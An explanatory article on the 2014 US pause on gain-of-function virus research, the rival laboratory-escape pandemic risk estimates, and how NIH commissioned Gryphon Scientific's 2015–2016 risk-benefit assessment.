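# The 2015–2016 Gryphon Scientific risk-benefit assessment of gain-of-function research

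## The 2014 funding pause and the terms of the dispute

Gain-of-function (GOF) research is laboratory work that gives an organism a new or stronger property. Most of it is uncontroversial. The dispute concerns a small group of experiments on viruses that might cause a pandemic. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for some of these experiments while it considered whether their benefits justified their dangers. To inform that decision, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to carry out a formal assessment. *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016) lists the assessment's four parts: laboratory accidents, deliberate acts against a laboratory, misuse of information, and benefits. The firm produced a draft in December 2015 and a final version in April 2016.

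### What virologists do, and why

In official questions and answers about the pause, the U.S. government (2014) defined gain of function as any modification of a biological agent that confers new or enhanced activity. Read literally, that definition covers much of ordinary biology. Paul Duprex, a virologist at Boston University, said at a federal meeting in October 2014 that growing a virus in cell culture could count, as could the work behind the measles vaccine, according to NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2014). Geneticists use the phrase neutrally. They describe a mutation as adding or removing a function compared with the wild-type strain, the virus as it occurs in nature.

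The policy dispute concerns a much narrower set of experiments, those that could make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Virologists do them partly because influenza viruses change all the time, and a researcher who knows which changes let a bird virus spread among mammals can look for those changes in samples from farms and markets. At a 2016 symposium recorded in the National Academies' *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), Carrie Wolinetz of NIH said the experiments help explain how pathogens and their hosts interact, help judge which emerging viruses might cause a pandemic, and inform public health planning and the development of vaccines and drugs. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) notes opponents' argument that other methods, including computer modeling, could be as effective.

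Discussions of how much harm an escaped virus could do often use two numbers, the reproduction number and the case fatality rate. Transmissibility is usually expressed as the reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people one infected person would infect in a population where nobody is immune. Chains of infection die out if R0 is below 1, and an outbreak can grow if it is above 1, although a single infection may still die out by chance. The case fatality rate is the share of known cases that end in death. It can overstate the danger to someone who catches the virus, because mild infections often go undiagnosed. The Congressional Research Service reports that the H5N1 strain of bird flu had an estimated case fatality rate of about 60% in people, compared with 1.1% in one US estimate for COVID-19. But H5N1 does not spread easily from person to person, and nearly all the known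 patients had been in contact with animals. People worry about GOF experiments because of the danger from a virus with both a high case fatality rate and a high R0.

Laboratories contain such viruses using four biosafety levels (BSL), each of which adds precautions to the one below. At BSL-2, the laboratory restricts access and staff wear gowns, gloves and eye protection. BSL-3 adds airflow controls and respirators. BSL-4 is for the most dangerous agents, and staff work in sealed suits with their own air supply or handle the agents inside sealed cabinets. H5N1 requires an enhanced version of BSL-3, where staff must also shower before leaving.

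NSABB's *Framework for Conducting Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015) separates several kinds of risk. Biosafety risk is the risk of harm from accidents. The most important accident here is a laboratory-acquired infection, which someone catches through laboratory work and may then pass on outside. Biosecurity risk is the risk of harm from deliberate acts such as theft, sabotage or an intentional release by an employee. Information risk is the risk that someone uses published results to make the pathogen. Gryphon counted it as part of biosecurity risk.

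### The ferret experiments

The dispute began over information risk. In the autumn of 2011, two groups submitted papers on H5N1, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin. Each had produced H5N1 viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as stand-ins for people. NIH had funded the work. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) described the main finding, that H5N1 had more potential to gain the ability to spread among mammals than scientists had believed.

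Before publication, the papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee that has advised the federal government since 2004 on biological research that could be misused. In December 2011 the board recommended that the published versions leave out the experimental details because it feared that terrorists could use them. Butler and Ledford report in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the board also feared publication would draw more laboratories into the work, making an accidental release more likely. In January 2012 influenza researchers announced a voluntary halt to such experiments, and the halt lasted about a year.

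The board changed its mind in March 2012 after reviewing revised manuscripts, some unpublished epidemiological data and security information. It concluded that the findings would help disease surveillance and did not appear to enable direct misuse. The vote was unanimous for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's, and both papers came out that June. Some federal oversight of this research existed before the pause. In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, introduced a special review for proposals that might yield H5N1 viruses able to spread through the air between mammals, and it later added the H7N9 strain.

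### The accidents of 2014

Three incidents at federal laboratories revived the argument and shifted it toward accidents. The first to become known was at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, where staff moved anthrax samples from a BSL-3 laboratory to BSL-2 laboratories in June 2014, believing the bacteria were dead. They then found signs that some might still be alive. CDC recommended antibiotics for 81 employees. None developed symptoms, and later tests suggested that the chance of any exposure had been very small. CDC's director, Frieden, told Congress in *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident* that the overriding cause was the lack of a written plan approved by senior staff.

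The second incident involved H5N1 itself. According to CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014), a scientist at the agency most likely let H5N1 get into a culture of a much milder bird flu on January 17. In March CDC sent some of that culture to a Department of Agriculture poultry laboratory in Georgia, where chickens died, though the milder virus should not have killed them. The Georgia laboratory identified the contaminant and told CDC on May 23, but CDC's senior leadership did not hear of it until July 9. The procedure the scientist described takes at least 90 minutes, but freezer and sign-out records showed that only 51 were available, including time to shower and change. The scientist admitted rushing to get to a noon meeting. Both laboratories had suitable containment, and CDC knew of no human exposure.

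On July 1, a scientist clearing out a cold-storage room on the NIH campus, in a building used by the Food and Drug Administration, found cardboard boxes holding 327 old vials. Six were labeled as smallpox virus, according to the FDA (2016). The World Health Organization had declared the disease eradicated decades earlier. CIDRAP's *More problems shutter CDC labs, prompt review* reported that tests on the six found live virus.

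None of the three incidents involved a GOF experiment, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. They still mattered to the dispute because confidence in GOF work depends on confidence in containment, and two of them began in high-containment laboratories at the country's leading public health agency. It is less clear how much they show about the odds of a pandemic, because a mix-up that stays inside BSL-3 is evidence of human error, but several further failures must follow before an error causes an outbreak.

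### Two camps

On July 14 the Cambridge Working Group (2014), whose members included the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, called for researchers to curtail the creation of new potential pandemic pathogens until there had been a quantitative, objective and credible assessment of the risks, benefits and safer alternatives. Later that month Scientists for Science responded that research on dangerous pathogens can be done safely, is essential to understanding and treating disease, and is already extensively regulated. CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens* reported that Fouchier and Kawaoka were among that group's 36 original signatories.

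The two sides were less clearly divided than the two statements suggest. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, signed both statements, and Arturo Casadevall signed only the first. In a submission included in NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022), they said that they saw important benefits in the work, worried about its safety, wanted a discussion, and had never supported a moratorium.

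Both camps had also asked for a risk assessment before the government ordered one, though of different kinds. The Cambridge group wanted a verdict on a class of experiments. Scientists for Science doubted that anyone could weigh risks against benefits accurately, because the results of basic research are often unexpected and build up over years. Yet it also wrote that any further discussion needed outside experts with the skills to conduct "actual risk assessments based on specific experiments and existing laboratories."

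### What the pause covered

On October 17, 2014, the U.S. government announced that it would release no new funding for projects "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more pathogenic, or more transmissible by the respiratory route, in mammals (U.S. government 2014). SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. Officials chose these viruses because they can make people seriously ill and spread through the air. The rule covered all influenza viruses, including seasonal ones.

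Surveillance and work on naturally occurring strains could continue unless the tests seemed likely to strengthen the virus. The pause did not cover computer modeling or experiments on isolated viral genes that produced no infectious virus. The head of a funding agency could grant an exception for research urgently needed to protect public health or national security.

Whether the pause covered a project depended on what a scientist could expect before the experiment began, which is a matter of judgment. Funding agencies settled doubtful cases one at a time. NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause and wrote to ask the researchers to assess whether it applied. Seven of the 18 later received exemptions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2025). The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Potential Risks and Benefits of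 Gain-of-Function Research* (2015) reports that several of the projects NIH let resume were attempts to develop an animal model for studying MERS.

The pause restricted federal funding but did not outlaw any research. The government stopped ongoing projects that it funded through contracts and asked researchers on grant-funded projects to halt voluntarily. It made the same request of scientists who had no federal funding. Private companies and foreign laboratories with their own money could continue.

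### The advisory board's two tasks

Five days after the announcement, NSABB met at NIH to receive its instructions. It was to advise on the design and conduct of a risk and benefit assessment, and then to recommend how the government should evaluate proposals for GOF studies. It could look beyond the three viruses if it saw reason to. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, were to hold two public meetings where researchers and others could comment, first on the assessment's design and later on the board's draft recommendations. The contractor, rather than NSABB, would do the calculations.

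At the same time, eleven members who had served since the board's creation were retiring. Four of them (Casadevall, Imperiale, Michael Osterholm and David Relman) had signed the Cambridge statement in July. The board that would judge the assessment was therefore largely new.

The government expected to have a new policy within a year. It took a little more than three. The main dates, most of them from the Congressional Research Service and the National Academies, are these:

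| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 17, 2014 | The government announces the funding pause |
| October 22, 2014 | NSABB receives its two tasks |
| December 15–16, 2014 | The National Academies hold their first symposium |
| May 5, 2015 | NSABB approves its advice on how to design the assessment |
| December 2015 | Gryphon's draft assessment and an NSABB working group's draft recommendations appear |
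| January 7–8, 2016 | NSABB meets to discuss the draft recommendations |
| March 10–11, 2016 | The National Academies hold their second symposium |
| April 2016 | Gryphon completes the final version |
| May 2016 | NSABB issues its final recommendations |
| January 2017 | The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy publishes guidance for agencies on reviewing such research |
| December 2017 | HHS adopts its own review framework, which releases it from the pause |

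## Rival estimates of pandemic risk before the assessment

Critics of the ferret experiments began estimating the odds of a laboratory-made pandemic well before the funding pause. Fouchier, who ran one of the laboratories that did the experiments, published his own estimate in January 2015. It was about 40 million times lower than the estimate he was responding to, although both calculations started from the same accident records.

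The estimates use the same basic calculation. Each multiplies the chance of an accident, usually a laboratory-acquired infection, per laboratory-year (one laboratory working for one year) by the chance that one infection grows into a pandemic, and then by the number of people the pandemic would kill. The result is the expected deaths, an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths comes to 1,000 expected deaths, though by far the most likely outcome is no deaths.

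### Adding up laboratories and years

Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and the journalism professor Edward Sylvester published an early estimate in 2012. Rozell (2015), in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research*, gives their inputs: a 0.003 chance per year that a laboratory releases a virus, and at least 42 laboratories worldwide working with potential pandemic viruses. Each laboratory therefore has a 0.997 chance of going a year without a release. Over 13 years, 42 laboratories make 546 laboratory-years, so the chance of no release is 0.997 raised to the power of 546, or about 0.19, and the chance of at least one is roughly 80%.

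The 0.003 was an assumption, and a release would not necessarily start a pandemic. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, instead calculated a rate from accident reports. US laboratories must report accidents with "select agents", the pathogens and toxins under the tightest federal controls. An average of 292 registered laboratories operated from 2004 to 2010, for a total of 2,044 laboratory-years. CDC recorded four infections in BSL-3 laboratories, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have an 18% chance of at least one escape.

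That rate has errors in both directions. The 2,044 includes BSL-2 and BSL-4 laboratories, because no separate count for BSL-3 was public, so the true BSL-3 rate must be higher. But Klotz and Sylvester counted all four infections as escapes into the community. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, note that none of the 11 infections CDC recorded in those years, across all biosafety levels, spread to anyone else.

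Klotz and Sylvester put the chance that an infected worker would seed a pandemic at between 1% and 30%. Their main estimate, a 27% chance of a pandemic over the decade, combined the top of that range with a much higher escape rate of 2.4% a year. They derived the 2.4% from a Department of Homeland Security study of a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas, which put the chance of a release at about 70% over 50 years. The department later cut its estimate more than 600-fold, to 0.11%. A National Research Council committee rejected the new figure, partly because it relied on overly optimistic rates of human error. Klotz and Sylvester sided with the committee because it had no stake in the project.

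### From an infection to a death toll

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) published the critics' best-known estimate two months into the pause, in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They used the same 0.2% infection rate and put the chance that one infection spreads worldwide at 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

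They assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's 7 billion people, as past influenza pandemics had, and that it would kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. The upper fatality rate was that of H5N1. They reported that a pandemic would cause 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, and that expected deaths per laboratory-year were 2,000 to 1.4 million. The 2 million figure appears to be an error, because their own inputs give a minimum of about 17 million deaths, and a 0.01% chance of 17 million deaths gives an expected number near the 2,000 they reported.

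A second set of records led to a higher estimate of the risk. BSL-3 laboratories at NIH's infectious disease institute had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one per 100 full-time workers each year. At that rate, expected deaths ranged from 10,000 to more than 10 million per worker-year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative. They said it might overstate the risk because most of this work happens in enhanced BSL-3 laboratories, workers may have vaccines and antiviral drugs, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. They said it might also understate the risk because it used only US accident rates and counted only deaths. They wanted people without a personal stake to direct the official assessment, though they had themselves concluded that the balance was "evidently unfavorable" for making avian influenza more transmissible.

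### Fouchier's answer

Lipsitch presented these figures in December 2014 at the National Academies' first symposium on the pause. Fouchier objected from the floor: "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense." The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council reported that Lipsitch invited anyone with better information to improve on the figures.

Fouchier's *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, a letter published the next month, did so for one laboratory, his own at Erasmus Medical Center. None of the infections in CDC's records involved a virus, so he began with a rate below one in 70,000 per person-year, 70,000 being roughly the number of person-years that workers had access to select agents. He then reduced it in three steps:

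- He divided by 10 for airtight cabinets, protective equipment, training, experienced staff and a rule that people handle animals in pairs.
- He multiplied by 0.35 because workers are vaccinated against H5N1, and influenza vaccines prevent about 65% of infections.
- He multiplied by 0.2 because workers take an antiviral drug after any possible exposure, which he credited with preventing 80% of infections.

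The result is less than one infection per 10 million person-years. Ten people had access to the laboratory, so this equals less than one infection per million years of operation.

Fouchier also started from the 5% to 60% chance of spread and cut it much further. He divided by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus, by another 100 because Erasmus would quarantine anyone exposed, and by 2 because the ferret viruses spread less well than pandemic strains. At the upper end of his range, an infection that spreads would happen once in 33 billion years, and he noted that the planet is 5 billion years old.

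The table gives each estimate per laboratory-year. Where a paper did not include such a figure, the one shown is the product of the paper's inputs.

| Estimate | Accident, per laboratory-year | Chance that one infection spreads | Pandemic, per laboratory-year | Expected deaths, per laboratory-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klotz and Sylvester, 2012 | 1 in 333 | Not part of the sum | – | – |
| Klotz and Sylvester, 2014 | 1 in 500 (worst case 1 in 42) | 1% to 30% | 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 1,700 (worst case 1 in 140) | Not given |
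| Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014 | 1 in 500 | 5% to 60% | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 to 1.4 million |
| Fouchier, 2015 | Below 1 in 1 million | 0.00025% to 0.003% | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | Not given |

Fouchier thought the critics' death tolls were unrealistic but gave no estimate of his own. This makes little difference to the result, because even a toll of 1.4 billion, multiplied by his highest probability, gives only about 0.04 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

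### Where the 40 million comes from

Little of the gap comes from the accident record. Counting no infections instead of four lowers the rate by a factor of 4, and counting ten workers instead of the average of 34 per registered laboratory lowers it by another factor of 3.4. Credit for safeguards against infection accounts for a factor of about 140. The remaining factor of 20,000 comes from the estimated chance that an infection spreads, and almost all of it is due to the two divisions by 100.

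In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby therefore disputed the estimated benefit of the safeguards. They called the factor of 10 for better containment arbitrary and objected similarly to the factor of 100 for quarantine. They argued that many of the workers in CDC's records already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so reducing the rate again counts the same protection twice. From clinical data, they estimated that shedding falls by a factor of 5 to 8, not 100. Safeguards in one laboratory also don't protect people elsewhere if dangerous material leaves by mistake, as it had at CDC.

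Quarantine also works only on exposures that somebody notices. Merler and colleagues simulated an escape in a population modeled on the Netherlands and found a 5% to 15% chance that nobody would detect it. If only 5% of infections went unnoticed, even perfect quarantine could reduce the average chance of spread by at most a factor of 20.

They also objected that Fouchier had miscalculated the upper limit on the infection rate. When an event has not happened in a given number of trials, the usual 95% upper limit on its rate is three divided by that number, but Fouchier had used one divided by it. Dividing three by 2,044 laboratory-years gives 0.15%, close to the 0.2% he was disputing. The proper limit would be higher still, because many of those laboratories worked on bacteria. The absence of viral infections in the US records is therefore weak evidence that virology is safer.

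Fouchier argued that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread less efficiently in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that this would reduce the benefits of the research more than its risks. If only one in four ferret-adapted strains were dangerous to humans, the estimated risk would fall to a quarter, which they still thought exceptionally high. But health officials who used the findings to identify threatening strains in nature would be wrong three times out of four. Fouchier considered the ferret a model like any other, useful for basic questions provided that researchers check the results before applying them to people.

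Klotz (2015), who later made similar calculations with Gryphon's figures, applied Fouchier's infection rate to 30 laboratories over ten years in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, dated April 2015, and got a 0.03% chance of an escape. With a 10% chance of spread and 140 million deaths, that gives 4,200 expected deaths, or 14 per laboratory per year. He thought no ethics board would approve a study with that toll. Replacing the 10% with Fouchier's highest figure for spread reduces the expected toll for all 30 laboratories over the decade to about one death.

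In *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”* (2015), Fouchier answered that "just over a handful" of laboratories did such work, all with rigorous safeguards. (*Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) gives a later count of 14 in 2017.) He conceded that the factor of 10 needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses, and that biosafety measures cannot stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out of the laboratory.

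By then everyone who had published an estimate had also taken a side, so officials had no neutral figure to use. Klotz and Sylvester wanted a ban for the time being, Lipsitch and Inglesby supported the moratorium, and Fouchier's own research was at stake. Both camps supported further assessment. Fouchier hoped the government's assessment would measure how well each safeguard works, and Lipsitch and Inglesby said they would leave the matter to impartial assessors.

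### What the symposium asked for

The December 2014 symposium drew 140 people, and its organizers did not seek a consensus. Charles Haas, an engineer at Drexel University, complained that people had debated final risk figures without first considering how people would be exposed or what dose would infect them, according to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council. He thought the existing estimates combined too many separate factors. He also wanted the assessment to include the risks of not doing the research, and he left policymakers to decide how much risk is acceptable.

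Baruch Fischhoff, a decision scientist at Carnegie Mellon, said that defining "risk" already involves value judgments. For example, an analyst can count deaths or years of life lost, and counting years gives more weight to the young. He recalled that reviewers of a 1975 study of nuclear reactor accidents could not tell whether its estimate for a core melt was too high or too low, but were certain that the study understated the uncertainty.

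Gavin Huntley-Fenner, a human-factors consultant, urged the assessors to expect error. He attributed 60% to 80% of aviation accidents to human factors and warned that an absence of rare accidents may only mean that people are watching the wrong indicators. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant, said that investigators recognize the cause of only about 20% of laboratory-acquired infections and that many countries under-report them. Rob Weyant of CDC offered more reassuring figures for 2005 to 2012: 1,059 reports of releases, ten resulting infections, and no known spread to the public.

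Other speakers discussed how the assessment should be conducted. David Relman asked for narrow definitions of the worrying experiments and for neutral sponsors. Monica Schoch-Spana, of the UPMC Center for Health Security, wanted the public, including people who live near the laboratories, to take part in the deliberations. Peter Hale of the Foundation for Vaccine Research said a single assessment would go out of date as the science, the number of laboratories and the security threat changed.

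### A prediction of failure

In July 2015, five months before Gryphon's draft appeared, Rozell, who works on technology and society at Stony Brook University, predicted that a conventional risk-benefit analysis would not settle the dispute. One reason was that the two sides disagreed about what counts as evidence. Fouchier set aside the CDC mishaps because they caused no infections and did not involve an engineered flu virus in an enhanced BSL-3 laboratory. His critics saw the same mishaps as evidence that the procedures his calculation relied on do fail.

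The benefits looked even harder to quantify. Scientists for Science had already pointed out that basic research is unpredictable, and its value also depends on health systems. A year into the 2009 influenza pandemic, for example, there was enough vaccine for only a quarter of the world's population. Scientists also could not yet predict a virus's behavior from its genes, which critics took as proof that the experiments had little practical use and supporters took as the reason to continue them.

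Rozell also doubted the value of expected deaths as a measure. A 0.1% chance of killing 999 people and a 99.9% chance of killing one have the same expected toll, but they are ethically different and call for different policies. He still thought the government's assessment could give the two sides common units and a common framework, and could prompt researchers to design safer experiments, for instance by substituting a less dangerous virus. He was more hopeful about agreement on safer experiments because Kawaoka had said at the symposium that alternative methods could serve for some of the research.

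## Commissioning the study from an outside contractor, 2015

Rozell's prediction concerned a study already under way. NIH had advertised for a contractor on December 24, 2014, eight days after the National Academies' first symposium ended, and hired Gryphon Scientific in March 2015. Choosing a consultancy gave the government an assessor that belonged to neither side of the debate. It also meant the assessors had to ask researchers how the work is done.

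### The contract

NIH's official notice, *Conducting Risk and Benefit Analysis on Gain-of Function Research Involving Pathogens* (2014), gave bidders until January 9, 2015, to submit an offer, a 16-day period that included Christmas and New Year. Only small businesses could bid, which for this kind of consulting meant firms with annual revenue of no more than $15 million. NIH planned a single time-and-materials contract, under which the client pays for the hours worked rather than a fixed price. This suited the study because NSABB had not yet settled its scope.

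Gryphon, a life sciences policy analysis group in Takoma Park, Maryland, won the $1.1 million contract in March, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. NSABB did not approve its advice on the study's design until May 5. At that day's meeting, Nicholas Evans, a medical ethics researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, complained that nobody had explained why NIH picked Gryphon or how it could choose a contractor before the design was complete, according to NSABB's minutes.

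NIH had attached a statement of work and evaluation criteria to its notice, so bidders knew how it would judge them, but the public can't tell from these documents why Gryphon won. NIH hurried because the government wanted a new policy within a year of the October announcement, and waiting for NSABB would have taken more than half of that time. The drawback was that NIH chose its experts before the board had decided what the study needed to cover.

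### NSABB's framework

A working group of 13 board members drafted the framework between December 2014 and April 2015, mostly by conference call. The full board approved it unanimously, with small changes. Several of the 12 guiding principles in NSABB's final text match requests from the December symposium. The contractor was to examine the risks of not doing the research, as Charles Haas had asked, and to allow for human error in the use of safeguards, as Gavin Huntley-Fenner had urged. It was to compare GOF experiments with safer alternatives, report ranges that reflected its confidence in the results, and give particular attention to unlikely events with severe consequences. The board added that a lack of good data was no reason to leave out a relevant question.

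NSABB wanted the study to consider seven kinds of risk: accidents, deliberate acts, misuse of published results, harm to agriculture, economic losses, a loss of public trust in science, and "proliferation", meaning the extra risk if more laboratories took up the work. It also wanted the study to consider five kinds of benefit: scientific knowledge, disease surveillance, medical products such as vaccines, better-informed public health decisions, and economic gains.

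The board also listed 14 types of event for the contractor to consider, including equipment failures, inventory errors, earthquakes, escaped animals and disgruntled employees. The list included accidents in laboratories with substandard safety, because other countries have different safety rules and people who copy an experiment may ignore the rules. It also covered the risks that the alternative experiments might carry.

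Board members disagreed about how broad the study should be. Some wanted to add bacteria or to focus on dangerous traits instead of particular pathogens. Christopher Park of the State Department argued for a narrow study, because critics would examine every element and each added pathogen or scenario was another chance for error. The board limited the study to the viruses covered by the pause, with seasonal flu, H5N1 and H7N9 representing influenza. Rocco Casagrande, who led the study for Gryphon, proposed describing each virus by measurable properties, such as how easily it spreads and how often it kills, so that the results could apply to other viruses with similar properties.

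The framework called for expressing risks and benefits in the same terms where possible. Casagrande told the board that it was not constructive to compare different types of risk or benefit as though they were the same, and that his team could only say how far each would increase. Gary Resnick, a board member, insisted that the results be comparable. The chair, Samuel Stanley, replied that hard numbers on benefits would be difficult to find and that the assessment would be only one input to the board's advice.

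### The team and its record

At the same meeting, Casagrande (2015) introduced the team in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. Gryphon supplied 14 people, and its subcontractors Signature Science and Abt Associates supplied eight more. Mark Kazmierczak led the work on accidents and Corey Meyer the work on benefits. Kavita Berger and Bob Stephan, a retired Air Force colonel, led the work on deliberate acts.

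Casagrande listed four earlier projects:

- site-specific risk assessments, with Signature Science, for the National Bio and Agro-defense Facility, a planned federal laboratory for animal diseases
- support for federal guidance to companies that make custom DNA and other synthetic nucleic acids
- an analysis of the risks and benefits of what the government keeps in its emergency medical stockpile
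- a similar analysis of whom to treat first after a nuclear attack

The first of these is the Kansas laboratory whose disputed risk estimates Klotz and Sylvester had discussed. Those estimates probably came from these assessments. If so, a National Research Council committee had already rejected work by some members of the team, in part because it assumed too little human error. That experience was relevant because any study of laboratory accidents could have the same weakness.

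None of the four projects was GOF research, and Pandora Report's *The Gryphon Scientific Biosecurity Collection* likewise describes the firm as a research and policy consultancy. Some team members may still have done GOF experiments, since Casagrande described the firm's projects, not the research careers of its 22 people, and four of the five leaders held doctorates. The record shows only that NIH hired a firm that presented itself as expert in risk and policy analysis, and that the firm went to working researchers for the details of the experiments.

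### Independent of whom?

The argument for hiring an outside firm is that no neutral estimate of the research's risks and benefits existed in early 2015, and a study by virologists or by their critics would have convinced only people who already agreed with it. A consultancy that does not run experiments on these viruses loses no grants or publications if the government restricts that work.

The argument against using an outside contractor is that much of the risk depends on details an outsider doesn't see. Fouchier's estimate, for example, depended on the safeguards in his laboratory. An analyst who has never worked there may overestimate or underestimate those safeguards.

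Gryphon's independence was also limited because its client, NIH, had funded the ferret experiments. NIH's Office of Science Policy managed the whole review and oversaw the contractor. Christopher Viggiani, NSABB's acting executive director, worked in that office, and NIH staff were to link Gryphon's work to the board's policy discussions. NSABB called Gryphon an independent contractor and the process a cooperative effort. Evans objected that nobody had explained the details or limits of that cooperation.

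A firm that depends on government contracts has a reason to please its client, and NIH had an interest in the research continuing. This doesn't show that NIH influenced any result, and in May there were no results yet. NSABB provided some protection because it met in public and most of its members came from outside the government. A sponsor with no research program in the field, the kind David Relman had asked for in December, would have provided more protection.

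### From work plan to results

Margie Lee, another board member, noticed in May that Gryphon's categories of risk and benefit did not match the framework's. Viggiani said that the firm would write a work plan over the next month and that the working group would decide whether it was satisfactory. According to NSABB's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* (2016), Gryphon presented the plan in June, and the working group received regular updates and some preliminary results starting in July and the full findings in November. Casagrande called the assessment an eight-month study.

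In September the firm reported to the full board. Casagrande, Meyer and Berger (2015), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, set out where their approach departed from the framework:

| NSABB's request | Gryphon's approach |
|---|---|
| Estimate how probable each benefit is | Describe the obstacles to each benefit, without probabilities |
| Focus on US research but account for work abroad | Model laboratories that lack some safeguards, and interview foreign experts about benefits; leave out how US policy affects other countries |
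| Assess risks to agriculture and benefits to animal health | Assess human health only |
| Assess economic and intellectual property risks | Assess human health only |

The team attributed the last two departures to a lack of information about how new strains would behave in poultry and pigs. NSABB had said that missing data did not justify leaving out a relevant issue, although Stanley had accepted in May that Gryphon might not have time to model everything. Casagrande and colleagues argued that the added danger to poultry was probably minimal, since natural bird flu strains are already highly contagious and deadly. That argument is reasonable for poultry, but it does not cover the economic cost of a human pandemic, which would be very large. The study's design therefore left its measure of harm incomplete.

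To assess proliferation, Gryphon used publications, funding records, laboratory space and interviews to estimate how many US research groups had the ability, and similar enough interests, to do GOF work. It arrived at about 40. Fouchier's count was far lower because he included only laboratories already doing such work. Gryphon also traced how three earlier discoveries had spread. Some barely spread, while the most popular attracted about 30 US groups and 70 worldwide.

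Gryphon's draft, dated December 8, ran to 1,001 pages. The working group published its own draft recommendations the same month, so it had only weeks to study the complete findings before proposing a policy based partly on them.

### Asking the people who do the work

Gryphon drew first on published research and turned to interviews where the literature had gaps. It interviewed 86 people, according to *Additional Interview Data* (Meyer and Casagrande, 2016). The interviewees included influenza and coronavirus researchers, from graduate students to heads of laboratories, as well as scientists in other fields and representatives of government and industry.

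Gryphon Scientific's *Interview Guides for Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) contains the interview questions, with separate sets for researchers, laboratory safety officials, hospital staff, local health officials, vaccine specialists, epidemic modelers, law enforcement and others. Interviewees received the relevant questions and a description of the study in advance, and the conversation could depart from the list.

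Gryphon asked researchers the most detailed questions, including how often they ran each experiment, how many animals they used and for how long, what protective equipment they wore at each step, and which tasks required more than one person. It also asked how staff made samples safe before taking them out of containment, and whether anyone checked that this had worked. Hospital staff were asked which tests they would run on a hypothetical patient with flu-like symptoms, and how many people the patient might meet before isolation. Local health officials estimated how many staff they could send to trace contacts.

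Gryphon told researchers that it was "not conducting an audit or compliance inspection" and promised to pool their answers instead of reporting them by laboratory. For example, it said the report might give a range of 1.4 to 3.8 animal experiments a month, with 2.3 as the most common value. Ranges like this were used as inputs for the accident models. In January 2016 Casagrande told the board that his team had interviewed only researchers for these details because "only personnel performing this work know these needed details," according to his slides in NSABB's presentation.

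### What interviews can supply

A distinction drawn by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans helps explain what this method could achieve. They use *interactional expertise* for the ability to discuss a field competently without being able to practice it, and *contributory expertise* for the ability to do the work itself. People acquire interactional expertise by spending a long time in conversation with practitioners. Collins developed the idea partly from his years among gravitational-wave physicists, whose technical arguments he could follow but whose experiments he could not have run.

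The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that *epistemic dependence*, or relying on what other people know because one cannot check it oneself, is often rational and that experts can't avoid it either. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone.

Interactional expertise answers part of the objection that Gryphon lacked first-hand knowledge. An assessor needs to understand an experiment well enough to see where it could go wrong, but does not need to be able to perform it. The team's interview guides suggest that it had a good deal of this understanding. They include a question about whether staff verify that a sample is inactive, which someone who knew nothing about laboratory work would not think to ask. A single interview is much less than the long immersion Collins and Evans had in mind, but the analysts already had scientific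 training. The team also consulted James Lloyd-Smith of UCLA, a specialist in epidemic modeling.

But an assessor who knows which questions to ask may still get false answers. Gryphon depended on its interviewees to answer accurately, which matters more for some questions than for others. A researcher, for example, knows how many ferret experiments the laboratory ran last year and has little reason to misstate the number. Gryphon could also compare answers from different laboratories, and it asked both researchers and safety officials some of the same questions about training and the response to an exposure.

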